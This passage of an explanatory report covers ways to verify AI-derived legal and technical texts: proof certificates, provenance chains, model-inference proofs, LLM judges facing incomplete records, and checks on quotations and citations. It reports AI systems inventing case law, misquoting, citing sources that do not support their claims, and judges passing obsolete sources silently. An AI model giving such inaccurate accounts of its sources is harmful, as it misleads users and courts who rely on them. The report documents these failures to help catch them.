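For the chatbot's answer, nearly all the risk is in the assumptions about claims and scores. If the model in the first step leaves out "even if nobody was hurt", the list contains only one claim, which is supported, all the arithmetic is right, and the kernel accepts the proof. To catch such omissions, Koomullil adds a test in which a program reduces both the answer and the combined claims to a standard form, and the two must match. The kernel can check that they match, but not that the standard form preserves the meaning.

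### The HotpotQA pilot

Koomullil tested the method on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that often require facts from several paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite split them into claims, and GPT-5 scored the claims. To create errors, Koomullil had one claim in each of 300 answers negated or otherwise altered, and kept the 264 in which at least two of three models flagged a contradiction.

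| Method | Altered answers blocked (of 264) | Unaltered answers blocked (of 203) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method, support threshold 0.50 | 100% | 6.4% |
| Full method, support threshold 0.90 | 100% | 22.7% |
| Contradiction scores only | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| Comparing five answers to the same question | 29.2% | 26.1% |

The system caught all the injected contradictions, but they were probably easy for it. GPT-5 wrote the alterations, was on the panel that selected them and then scored the claims, so the test contained few contradictions that GPT-5 would miss. The 6.4% figure comes from the lowest threshold in the trial, while the registered threshold was 0.90. Koomullil also documents rewording three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs.

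The third row of the table shows a much simpler method that blocks an answer if any claim has a high enough contradiction score. It missed about six altered answers that the full method blocked, and wrongly blocked about four fewer unaltered ones. On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from GPT-5's contradiction scores.

Showing GPT-5 the source paragraphs together instead of one at a time made a larger difference than anything the kernel checks. The system blocked 35.0% of the unaltered answers when GPT-5 saw the paragraphs one at a time and 6.4% when it saw them together, because no single paragraph supported a claim that combined facts from two of them. Lean would have accepted the certificates in both versions.

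Checking a certificate takes less than a second, but producing one requires many extra model calls. Koomullil roughly estimates that the most thorough settings cost 5 to 20 times as much as the answer alone. Koomullil plans to combine all the certificates for an answer into a single record, the Universal Assurance Card. Its verdict can be that the whole answer passes, that it passes with named gaps, that only some of its claims pass, or that the system should not answer. As of May 2026, Koomullil had specified the card in Lean's notation but had not compiled it or tried it on real answers.

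### A proof about extracted data

All such systems for prose check something other than the text the user reads. In Koomullil's system, for example, the kernel checks a list of claims and scores. Proof-carrying code avoids this difficulty because the operating system computes the formula from the same code that it then runs.

Let e be the step that extracts structured data from a text, S the source and T the derived text. The kernel can prove that e(S) and e(T) stand in the right relation. What the user needs is S ≈ T, that the texts themselves do. The proof about the data supports this only if e keeps everything that the specification depends on. For the reporting clause, suppose e records who must act, what they must do and by when, but has no field for exceptions. The clause and a summary without its exception then give the same record:

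`operator; report incident; 30 days`

A proof that the two records are equal is valid, and the summary is still wrong.

An extraction error is more dangerous when it occurs in both texts. If e misses the exception in only one text, the records differ and the checker rejects the output, perhaps wrongly. If e misses it in both, the checker accepts the output. Using the same model to extract from both texts makes a repeated mistake more likely.

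Small error rates also compound. If a model extracts each provision correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it extracts all 50 provisions of an act correctly only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). A later proof cannot raise that figure.

Another of Koomullil's certificates concerns embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. Embeddings can lose something as basic as the word "not". For 209 short questions, Koomullil compared harmless rewordings with edits that changed the meaning, such as negations. With the better of two embedding models, every harmless rewording lay closer to the original than any harmful edit for only 30% of the questions. A negation changes one or two words, while a paraphrase can change nearly all of them. For 64 longer paragraphs, the figure was 100%. The proofs about distances were valid in both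 tests.

Rules that people write can be incomplete too. Koomullil's certificate for AI agents depends on none of the five assumptions. It requires every action to meet written conditions, such as that the user owns a file before the agent deletes it. In a test with 18 unsafe file operations, the certificate system blocked 12, while a list of forbidden commands blocked 5. Of the six operations that the certificate system missed, five were deletions that the conditions allowed, and the sixth broke a condition that nobody had included for that operation.

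The Lean proofs are still useful because an auditor can repeat the check without access to the model, and a system cannot report a contradicted share of zero while its own labels show contradictions. The list of assumptions also shows an auditor where to look. But adding up weights and comparing them with a threshold is the part least likely to go wrong, and a short, well-tested program could do it almost as reliably.

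The larger gains are in the extraction. The trusted base stays small when an ordinary program can do the extraction, as with dates, amounts and section numbers. If extraction takes judgement, a person can check the structured version of a statute once, and the system can reuse it for thousands of outputs. A fixed template can also generate the derived text from that structured version, so nothing has to be extracted from the output. The text will be stiff, and any mistake the person missed will appear in every output.

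Even perfect extraction does not show that S was the right source. If the system retrieves a repealed version of the reporting clause, every claim in the answer may match that version and every proof may pass. Koomullil's card has a field for a digital fingerprint of the source collection, which would reveal any change to the collection since the system recorded the fingerprint, but not that the collection was already out of date.

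## Records of where a text came from

To notice that a source is out of date, someone has to know exactly which source the system used. A *provenance record* lists the sources, steps and tools used to produce a text.

### A chain for the reporting clause

Suppose the reporting clause is section 4 of an invented Act 12 of 2019, and a later act shortened its deadline from 30 days to 14 as of 1 July 2025. A ministry wants a plain-language version for its website. A program extracts the section from the official PDF, a language model rewrites it, a checker compares the two texts, and an editor publishes the result.

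Each step adds an entry to the record that identifies files by their *hash*, a fixed-length number that a program computes from a file's exact contents. With SHA-256, a common method, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash, so any change to a file changes its hash.

| Entry | Contents | What it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Source | Act 12 of 2019 in English, as in force from 1 July 2025; hash of the PDF; the official publisher's signature | Confusion with the 30-day wording; a forged or altered PDF |
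| 2. Extraction | Hash of the PDF; program and version; hash of the extracted section | A section from some other file, since anyone can run the program again and compare |
| 3. Rewriting | Hash of the section; model, settings and instructions; hash of the rewrite | A later dispute about which model and instructions the ministry said it used |
| 4. Check | Hashes of the section and the rewrite; checker and version; verdict | Presenting the approval of an earlier draft as approval of this one |
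| 5. Publication | Hash of the rewrite; editor; date | A web page that differs from the text that passed |

The ministry signs every entry, and each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If someone edits entry 3 to name a different model, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 4. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite entries 4 and 5 too, and sign all three again with the ministry's key.

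The ministry has that key, so it could rewrite its own past records. Anyone could also delete entries from the end of the chain, since the remaining entries would still link correctly. Depositing the latest hash with an outside party, such as a public archive, would expose both kinds of tampering.

Entry 3 is weaker than the others. An ordinary program extracts the same text every time, but a language model usually writes something different on each run, so repeating the model's step proves little. The signature shows that the ministry named a certain model, but readers have to trust that the ministry used it.

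### PROV and Akoma Ntoso

Different organizations may write different parts of a chain, so they need a common vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published one, called PROV, in 2013. It describes *entities* (such as files), *activities* (such as a run of a program) and *agents* (the people, organizations or software responsible). In PROV's terms, the rewriting activity `used` the extracted section, and the rewrite `wasGeneratedBy` that activity and `wasDerivedFrom` the section. A program can follow these relations back from the web page to the act. PROV does not require hashes or signatures and has no system of its own for naming versions of a law.

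Akoma Ntoso, an XML format for legal and parliamentary documents, does have such a system. OASIS's *Akoma Ntoso Naming Convention Version 1.0* (2019), from the standards organization that maintains the format, distinguishes four levels:

- The *work* is the law in the abstract, whatever its current wording.
- An *expression* is one version of the wording in one language.
- A *manifestation* is that version in one format, such as PDF.
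- An *item* is one copy of that file on a particular computer.

Laws usually cite other laws as works, without specifying a version. A checker needs a specific version, called an expression, because two versions of the same act can contain different deadlines. A hash identifies a manifestation, which is the expression in a particular format, because a PDF and a web page with identical wording are different files.

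The identifiers below, which OASIS gives as examples, all refer to Act 2 of 2004 of Sierra Leone.

| Identifier | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| `/akn/sl/act/2004-02-13/2` | The act in general |
| `/akn/sl/act/2004-02-13/2/eng@` | The original English version |
| `/akn/sl/act/2004-02-13/2/eng@2004-07-21` | The English version as amended in July 2004 |
| `/akn/sl/act/2004-02-13/2/eng:2007-01-01` | The English version with the last amendments before 1 January 2007 |
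| `/akn/sl/act/2004-02-13/2/eng` | The English version in force when someone opens the link |

The last form is useful for a reader who wants the current law, but it is wrong for a provenance record. In 2024 it would have pointed to a version of the reporting clause with a 30-day deadline, and today it would point to one with a 14-day deadline. It differs from the identifier of the original version by a single character.

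Sometimes one date is not enough to identify a version. Another of the examples is a Uruguayan act as of December 2009, including a change that the legislature made in 2010 and applied retroactively. Its identifier contains both dates. Without the second date, a record could not show whether the ministry had used the 2009 text with or without the retroactive change.

Version 2.0 of Akoma Ntoso became an OASIS standard in October 2026, according to its co-editor Grant Vergottini. It adds elements for schedules, definitions and court judgments, and support for non-Gregorian dates. The overall architecture stays the same (OASIS, *Public Review Open*, 2026).

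### Authenticating published law

Anyone can attach a correct identifier to a false text, so the official publisher has to vouch for the text itself. The European Union, for example, signs its Official Journal electronically. A signature on one file shows who issued it, but not whether a newer version exists.

The Archive Framework (TAF) covers the whole history of a collection of laws. The nonprofit Open Law Library created it in 2019 with a security laboratory at New York University, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Preserving the Letter and the Context of the Law Through TAF* (2026). It stores laws in Git, the system most programmers use to keep successive versions of their code. Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) designed it to protect collections of laws from unauthorized changes.

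TAF builds on The Update Framework, which secures software updates. Someone installing an update only needs to know that the latest version is genuine, but a court may need the law as it stood ten years ago. Vaderna points out that the older framework does not guarantee that every past version was authentic. In TAF, officials explicitly approve each new state of the law, and the publisher can require signatures from several of them, so that one stolen key is not enough to approve a change. The approved states form a single ordered chain, and a user's program checks them in sequence before accepting any changes, as Open Law Library's *Updater Implementation* describes.

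This shows that the publisher approved a text and where it belongs in the sequence. If the publisher's staff made a mistake while adding an amendment to the act, TAF authenticates the text with the mistake in it.

### The source, the model and the result

A signed record can make a text look more reliable than it is. "This is the source", "this model produced the text" and "the text is right" are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. The rewrite from the first section, which replaced a duty with "you should tell the regulator", would still be wrong even if it came with a genuine source and an accurate record of the model that wrote it.

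Identifiers, hashes and the publisher's signature support the claim about the source. For the claim about the model, there are now cryptographic proofs. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that proves that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular prompt. It works as follows:

1. Someone publishes a *commitment* to the model, a kind of fingerprint of its weights. For a model with public weights, anyone can recompute it.
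2. The user sends a prompt and a random number, which fixes the model's random choices in advance.
3. The server returns the text with a proof.
4. The user's program checks that a model with those weights, given that prompt and number, produces exactly those tokens and stops exactly there. It needs neither the weights nor a second run of the model.

Solberg measured this on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. The lengths in the table include the prompt.

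| Text covered | Time to prove, one GPU | Proof size | Time to verify, one CPU core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Four texts of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |

Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. At public GPU prices, the shortest proof costs about 6 cents, which is affordable for an official document but expensive for a chat message. The proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model. The system therefore only suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights and needs only about 18.8 MB per request, but by default each proof covers a single token.

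Sable proves statements about a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, that version's first choice for the next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. An error rate measured on the original model therefore doesn't apply exactly to the whole-number version.

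Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work of proving by covering only a random sample of the computation. Their proof for Llama-2-70B is only 4.34 MiB, but it covers 5 of the 163 parts they divide a run into. The parts that handle the prompt and the answer are always included, and the other three are chosen at random. If exactly one of the remaining 161 parts is wrong, the chance of catching it is 3 in 161, or about 1.9%.

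None of these proofs shows whether the text is right. A checker that doesn't trust the producer has little need to know which model produced the text. The proofs could be more useful when the checker is a language model, because they could show that the agreed model really ran with the agreed instructions and answered "accept", though that answer might still have been wrong.

### When the record has gaps

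Every entry in a chain can be correct even though the source is obsolete, if the system has no record that a later document replaced it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests whether a language-model judge detects that a source is obsolete when the list of replacements is incomplete.

They used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, so the right answers were known in advance. For each of 48 replacements, the team wrote a question of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this topic?" and prepared four answers:

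- a wrong one, which cites the old RFC after its replacement;
- a correct one, which cites the new RFC;
- a correct one, which cites the old RFC for a date before the replacement existed;
- a correct one about a different pair of RFCs, where the newer document updates the older one but leaves it in force.

The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In most versions of the test, it also saw a line from an amendment record giving the cited RFC's status. An answer counted as caught only if the judge's reason was that another document had replaced the cited one.

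With a correct record, three judges caught all 48 wrong answers and the fourth caught 47. An ordinary program that looks up the RFC in the record would also catch all 48. Shah and colleagues then randomly deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 obsolete RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
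| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record at all. The same thing happened when the team deleted a different random half, which shared 12 replacements with the first. Gemini fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0. The wording "no replacement recorded", which is true even when the record has a gap, hardly helped.

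The judges passed nearly all of the missed answers without comment, partly because the reply format had no way to report a conflict between the record and the documents. When the team added a way, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 cases, but the other judges used it for at most three.

When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the cases it had missed with the record alone, though Claude had too few cases to rule out chance. The warning also brought back false alarms, in which judges wrongly reported updated RFCs as replaced. Without the record, each judge made this mistake on 6 to 9 of the 48 updated RFCs. With the record, Claude made it on 4 and the others on none. With the warning added, Gemini made it on 6, Claude on 7 and GPT-5.5 on 8. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, without weighing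 one against the other.

The other correct answers caused few problems. Without a record, each judge wrongly called the cited RFC out of date in at most 3 of 48 cases of either kind. Such answers are still worth including in a test because they can reveal a judge that objects to right and wrong answers alike. In an earlier trial, a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers but also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that were correct for their date.

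The judges understandably trusted a record that gave no sign of being incomplete, but a judge that repeats the record adds nothing to a simple lookup. These results suggest that a program should look up the status in the record, a judge should assess the documents without seeing the record, and a person should review any case where the judge and the record disagree. With Gemini as the judge, this would have sent a person 23 obsolete citations from the 24 gaps, along with false alarms on 6 of the 48 updated RFCs.

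This might work less well for law. A new RFC often repeats the old one's title and much of its abstract, which makes the replacement easy to guess. Without a record, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of the 15 replacements with clearly different titles, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. The test also covered only the replacement of whole documents, while an amending act often changes a few words in one section. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

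### Answering from the wrong version

The current version of a law is not always the right one either, because courts generally apply the law that was in force at the time. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half of them, and 67% of those from the Supreme Court, cite law that has since changed.

In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused the claim because the relevant section of the law did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given the current section produced the answer that the sister should receive the money, but the same model matched the court's decision when given the section as it stood in 2014.

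To measure the effect, the team gave 13 open-weight models 1,670 items drawn from such decisions, together with the sections the court had relied on. The team supplied these sections either as in force on the day of the decision or in their current wording. A panel of three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the rules of the Thai bar examination. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points where the law had been amended, and by 0.79 points where it had been repealed and there was often no current text to show. Where the law had not changed, the difference was 0.01.

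These averages are small compared with the models' other errors, since none of the 13 scored above 5.8 even with the right text. But the best model, Muse Glimmer 30B, lost the most points, 0.45 on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law.

The average for amended law also combines two different groups. In 331 items, the amendment changed only the wording, for example from "the man and the woman" to "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property, and using the current text caused no loss. In the other 428, the amendment changed the rule the question depended on, and the loss was 0.45 points. Large edits caused almost no loss if they changed only the wording, while the smaller edits that changed a rule still caused an average loss of 0.21 points. One amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with "section 115", which removed a protection for buyers that had decided the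 case.

In a further test, the models had to find the law themselves with a search tool. When a program limited the search to the law in force on the day of the decision, they scored 0.11 points higher on amended law and 0.47 points higher on repealed law than when they searched current law. This date filter meant the models never had to choose a version. The gain came from the models that used the search tool, and several of the smaller ones rarely or never used it.

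Checking the citations would not have revealed the problem. Where an amendment had changed the rule, using the current text lowered the models' scores for citing the right sections by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The section numbers were mostly still correct, but the content of the sections had changed.

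## Exact checks on copied text, numbers, quotations and citations

Once a system has the right version of a source, an ordinary program can check anything copied from it into the derived text, because a copy either matches the source or doesn't. In a format conversion, the whole output should be a copy.

Bansal, Jindal and Wang (2026), in *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap*, describe how the legal publisher Thomson Reuters converts US state bills from PDF into XML, a format in which tags mark what each piece of text is. One of their examples is an Idaho bill of 2025 that changes how a state commission sends out notices of hearings. In simplified XML, the change looks like this:

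```
<para>... or by
  <deleted>registered or certified mail</deleted>
  <added>email or certified mail</added> ...</para>
```

A *schema* specifies which tags may appear where, and a program can check any file against it. If a model swaps the two tags, the bill appears to abolish email and introduce registered mail, but the file is still valid because the schema allows both tags at that point. A valid file can also contain the wrong number of days or be missing a sentence.

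### Measuring a conversion

Bansal and colleagues therefore measure the content separately, by comparing each output with a correct reference version.

For the wording, they use *normalized edit distance*. Lev(G, P) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the reference G into the output P, and |G| is the length of G in characters:

text score = 1 − Lev(G, P) / max(|G|, |P|)

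The program first standardizes spaces, dashes, quotation marks and capitals. The reporting clause from the first section has 106 characters. If a converter misreads "30 days" as "80 days", one substitution repairs it, and the score is 1 − 1/106 ≈ 0.991. If the converter leaves a stray "Page 12" in the middle of the sentence, it adds eight characters including a space, and the score falls to 1 − 8/114 ≈ 0.930, even though this error is harmless. These scores are useful for comparing systems, but a checker that has to accept or reject a single text should require an edit distance of zero.

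*Tree-edit similarity* ignores the words and compares how the tags nest. It uses the same formula, but counts tags inserted, deleted or renamed instead of characters:

structure score = 1 − TED(G, P) / max(nodes in G, nodes in P)

A section might contain a heading, two paragraphs and the closing words "unless the incident caused no injury", which makes five nodes counting the section itself. If the converter puts the closing words inside the second paragraph, every word is still in order, so the text score is 1. But the exception now seems to apply only to the second paragraph. Moving the node back takes one deletion and one insertion, so the structure score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

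For amendments, the program lists every inserted or deleted span with its tag and counts exact matches:

F1 = 2 × matched / (2 × matched + extra + missing)

When the tags in the Idaho bill are swapped, neither span matches and F1 is 0, although the text score is again 1. F1 ignores where a span appears. When Bansal and colleagues also compared the words just before each span, 88.1% of the matches remained, so at most 11.9% were in the wrong place.

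Citations get two scores of the same kind, one for finding and tagging each citation and one for attaching the right identifier, which is the code that a database of statutes uses for the cited section.

### Three models in three set-ups

Bansal and colleagues converted 153 bills from Idaho and New Jersey with three Claude models. Each model worked alone, as a single agent with 47 software tools, and in a pipeline that divides the same tools among seven specialized agents and saves their intermediate results. The overall score is the average of the text, structure and amendment scores.

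| Model | Overall: alone | Overall: single agent | Overall: pipeline | Identifiers: alone | Identifiers: single agent | Identifiers: pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.677 | 0.872 | 0.948 | 0.024 | 0.103 | 0.801 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.807 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.282 | 0.881 | 0.954 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.806 | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.232 | 0.593 | 0.943 |

Haiku, the weakest model, scored higher in the pipeline (0.948) than Opus, nominally the strongest, did alone (0.806). The single agent had the same tools, so the last improvement must come from how the pipeline organizes the work. However, the team did not separately test the division of labor and the saved results.

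Citation lookup explains most of the rise in the identifier scores, but not the overall scores, which leave citations out. A model can't reliably work out a publisher's identifiers from its training, so it has to look them up. Sonnet and Opus did so once they had the tool. Haiku mostly did so only in the pipeline, where one agent was dedicated to lookup. Of the 167 pipeline outputs with citations, 32 still contained errors, and in 23 of those the system silently dropped some of the citations.

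The pipeline also produced fewer very bad documents. The share with an overall score below 0.70 was 31% for the models alone, 8% for the single agent and 4% for the pipeline. But Haiku's average text score in the pipeline was 0.982, which would still leave roughly 100 characters to correct in a bill of median length (about 5,800 characters).

### Checking without a reference text

All these scores depend on reference versions, which in this study came from an older production system and which an expert then corrected. In live use there is no reference version, since anyone who had one would not need the conversion. Several checks can still run against the source alone:

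- If the PDF contains actual characters and not just a scanned image, a program can extract them, remove the tags from the XML and compare the two texts, ignoring page headers and line numbers. This check would catch "80 days". It would also catch a failure that Bansal and colleagues saw in the single-agent set-up, where a bill of 302,000 characters came out with about 4,700.
- A program can compare the tags for deleted and added text with the strikethrough and underlining on the page.
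- It can look up every identifier and confirm that it belongs to the section named in the text.

The structure is harder to check, because a PDF records where words appear on the page but often not how the text is nested. Numbering such as (1), (a) and (i) shows most of the nesting, but indentation may be the only clue to where closing words after a list belong. A scanned page has no characters to compare the output with, so the best substitute is a second, independent reading of the image, with a person resolving any differences.

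### Numbers, units and tolerances

Technical manuals contain many quantities that a derived text has to preserve, sometimes in other units. A program can extract the quantities from both texts, convert them to common units and compare them.

Suppose a manual specifies a bolt torque of 25 ± 2 newton-meters, or 23 to 27, and an American edition gives it as "17 to 20 pound-feet". One pound-foot is about 1.356 newton-meters, so the new range is 23.05 to 27.12 newton-meters. The program should reject it because its upper end is outside the tolerance, although the rounding looks harmless. It could accept "17 to 19.9 pound-feet", which ends at 26.98 newton-meters. The rule that the derived text may allow only what the source allows is a form of refinement.

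Comparing only the numbers misses errors in what they refer to. If the front bolts need 25 newton-meters and the rear bolts 40, a text that swaps them still contains both numbers. Changing "at least 25" to "at most 25" also leaves the number the same. To catch these errors, the program must also extract which part each number applies to and whether it is a minimum or a maximum, which is harder to do reliably.

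The available measurements come from general fact-checking. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) combines three language models with a few fixed rules, one of which compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. That rule and one other together decided only 189 of 29,320 test cases. Either few claims had wrong numbers, or the models had usually caught them already.

A cruder check is only whether a figure appears in the cited source. According to the blog post *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (The AI Downside, 2026), Haus Research examined 1,826 citations from the AI search engine Perplexity and found that 34.7% led to pages that would not open or contained none of the cited figures. Some of those pages may have given the same figure in another form.

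### Quotations

A program can check a quotation by searching for it in the source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and support each claim with a quotation. Their program accepted a quotation if it matched the cited section exactly, differed only in formatting, or used an ellipsis to mark words left out of the middle. All 1,065 quotations from Claude Opus 5 passed, 99.5% of them as exact matches. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 783 quotations, of which 69% passed.

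Looser matching lets errors through. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses the novelty of ideas in scientific papers, accepts quotations with a match score above 0.6. The reporting clause with "80 days" shares 17 of its 18 words with the original, so a similar rule would very probably accept it.

An accurate quotation may still fail to support the claim it accompanies. Opus 5 supplied at least one accurate quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the passage it quoted recommended the aspirin without a starting time. The best model on this measure, GPT-5 mini, fully supported 78.3% of its claims. Another language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 claims.

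Most of Opus 5's claims had support in the guidelines, and those first judged unsupported had usually failed because the model quoted too little. The supported share rose from 37.1% to 85.1% when the judge searched the sections that Opus 5 had read.

Quoting too little can also mislead. "An operator must report an incident to the regulator within 30 days" exactly matches part of the reporting clause but stops just before the exception.

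### Citations

The simplest test of a citation is whether the cited document exists. For US court decisions, the nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free tool that checks citations against the more than 18 million in its CourtListener database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the tool does not test whether a case supports the point a lawyer cites it for, which still takes a careful read.

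In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI agents can do both jobs. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appellate briefs written before 2022, planted errors in 500 of them, and added 300 case summaries written by language models, most of which were wrong. The agents could search CourtListener and the web. The table shows the share of each kind of error that two of the agents found in the 390 test items.

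| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| One or two words of a quotation are wrong | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| A real case does not support the statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Page numbers were the hardest to check, largely because free databases often lack them. About a fifth of the court opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. A plain text search would find all the misquotations without a language model, provided it had the full opinion.

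GPT-5 was thorough but raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted or otherwise confirmed error, compared with 76.1% for Claude Code.

Gaps in the database also cause false rejections. Lookups in CourtListener failed for about 10% of the 27,949 citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, mostly because those citations used the numbering of commercial databases. A simple lookup would reject all of them. Of the 132 correct citations of this kind among the test items, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as errors, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The better agents made fewer of these mistakes because they looked for other evidence that the case existed. Cross-references within a statute are easier to check, since the official publisher can supply a complete list of sections.

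Researchers have measured AI tools' legal errors in different ways, so the rates are not directly comparable. A 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), found hallucination rates of 58% to 88% when general chatbots answered questions about federal cases. Magesh and colleagues measured lower rates of 17% to 33% in 2025 for legal research tools that search a database before answering, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Liu and colleagues counted only citations with an invented case or a mismatched name, which made up 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations.

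People also make such mistakes. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites a 2015 review of medical papers that estimated a total error rate of 25.4% in how authors represented their sources, including 11.9% for major errors.

### What an existence check would catch in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings with AI-generated errors. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. In June, Liu and colleagues had described a steady rise. The recent figures may grow as more decisions come to light.

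Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on false material. Invented citations are the most frequent type of error, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers cases up to mid-December 2025. But an invented case is the easiest error for a court to notice, so the other types are probably more common than the database suggests.

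The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT and were fined $5,000 jointly with their firm. Charlotin lists ten instances of invented case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. An existence check would have caught only the invented case law. For a Kansas appeal from January 2026, Charlotin lists three invented items, two misrepresentations and one overturned precedent, so the check would have caught half of the errors. It would have caught nothing in *Harvey v. Torrent Leasing*, a Nevada case from December 2025, for which Charlotin lists only a false quotation and a misrepresentation.

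A text search could have caught the false quotation in the Nevada case, but a writer can easily avoid that check by removing the quotation marks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. Neither a citation lookup nor a text search would have found the remaining errors, because the cases were real and the corrected passages were no longer presented as quotations.

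## Checking consolidated statutes

Most of a consolidated statute is copied from the earlier version, and the amending acts supply the rest. Consolidation is therefore the textual task closest to compiling a program, because existing documents determine the correct output. Silber (2023), in *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law*, argues that a consolidator should apply changes to the letter, without interpreting them.

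People still do most of this work by hand. Japan's Digital Agency (2024) describes the consolidated text as the result of a "string operation", but reports that creating and checking it takes manual work. The agency's *令和7年度「法制事務における生成AIの活用等に関する技術検証」報告* (2026) covers four generative AI tools for legislative staff, none of which applies amendments: a chatbot for drafting manuals, a search for precedents, a drafting assistant, and a tool that finds rules requiring visual inspections or paper notices.

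Manual consolidation causes delays. In *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) report that the website Laws on the Internet, which publishes current German federal law, had not integrated a data protection act of May 2024 by the end of July 2025. They also describe a German court that applied outdated rules. In October 2019, it banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium because of noise limits that a revised regulation had raised by five decibels two years earlier.

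### Amendments as operations

A program can apply or check an amendment only if it has the amendment in a fixed form. For the reporting clause, the change that took effect in July 2025 looks like this:

```
replace
  place:      Act 12 of 2019, section 4
  old words:  "30 days"
  new words:  "14 days"
  in force:   1 July 2025
```

A *typed operation* belongs to one of a few kinds, each with its own fields. An insertion has no old words but needs a position, and a repeal has no new words. *Formalizing and automating regulatory document versioning* (Huynh, 2023) used four kinds (delete, insert, renumber and amend) for vehicle regulations from the United Nations and the US government.

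Silber's tool Legistix produces such operations from French amending acts by matching patterns in their wording. Silber's example is an act of October 2022 that changes who can become a judge of a commercial court. One of its instructions replaces the second occurrence of "and" in point 1° with "or". Legistix turns this into

`v1.replace(pI.par("2"), v1.par("1°"), ("and", 2), "or")`

Here `v1` is the new version of the article, `pI.par("2")` is where the instruction appears in the amending act, and `v1.par("1°")` is the place to change. Every operation points back to its instruction, so a reviewer can compare the two. A single instruction can produce several operations. For example, the same act inserts "rescue," after "judicial" in points 3° and 4°, which takes two operations.

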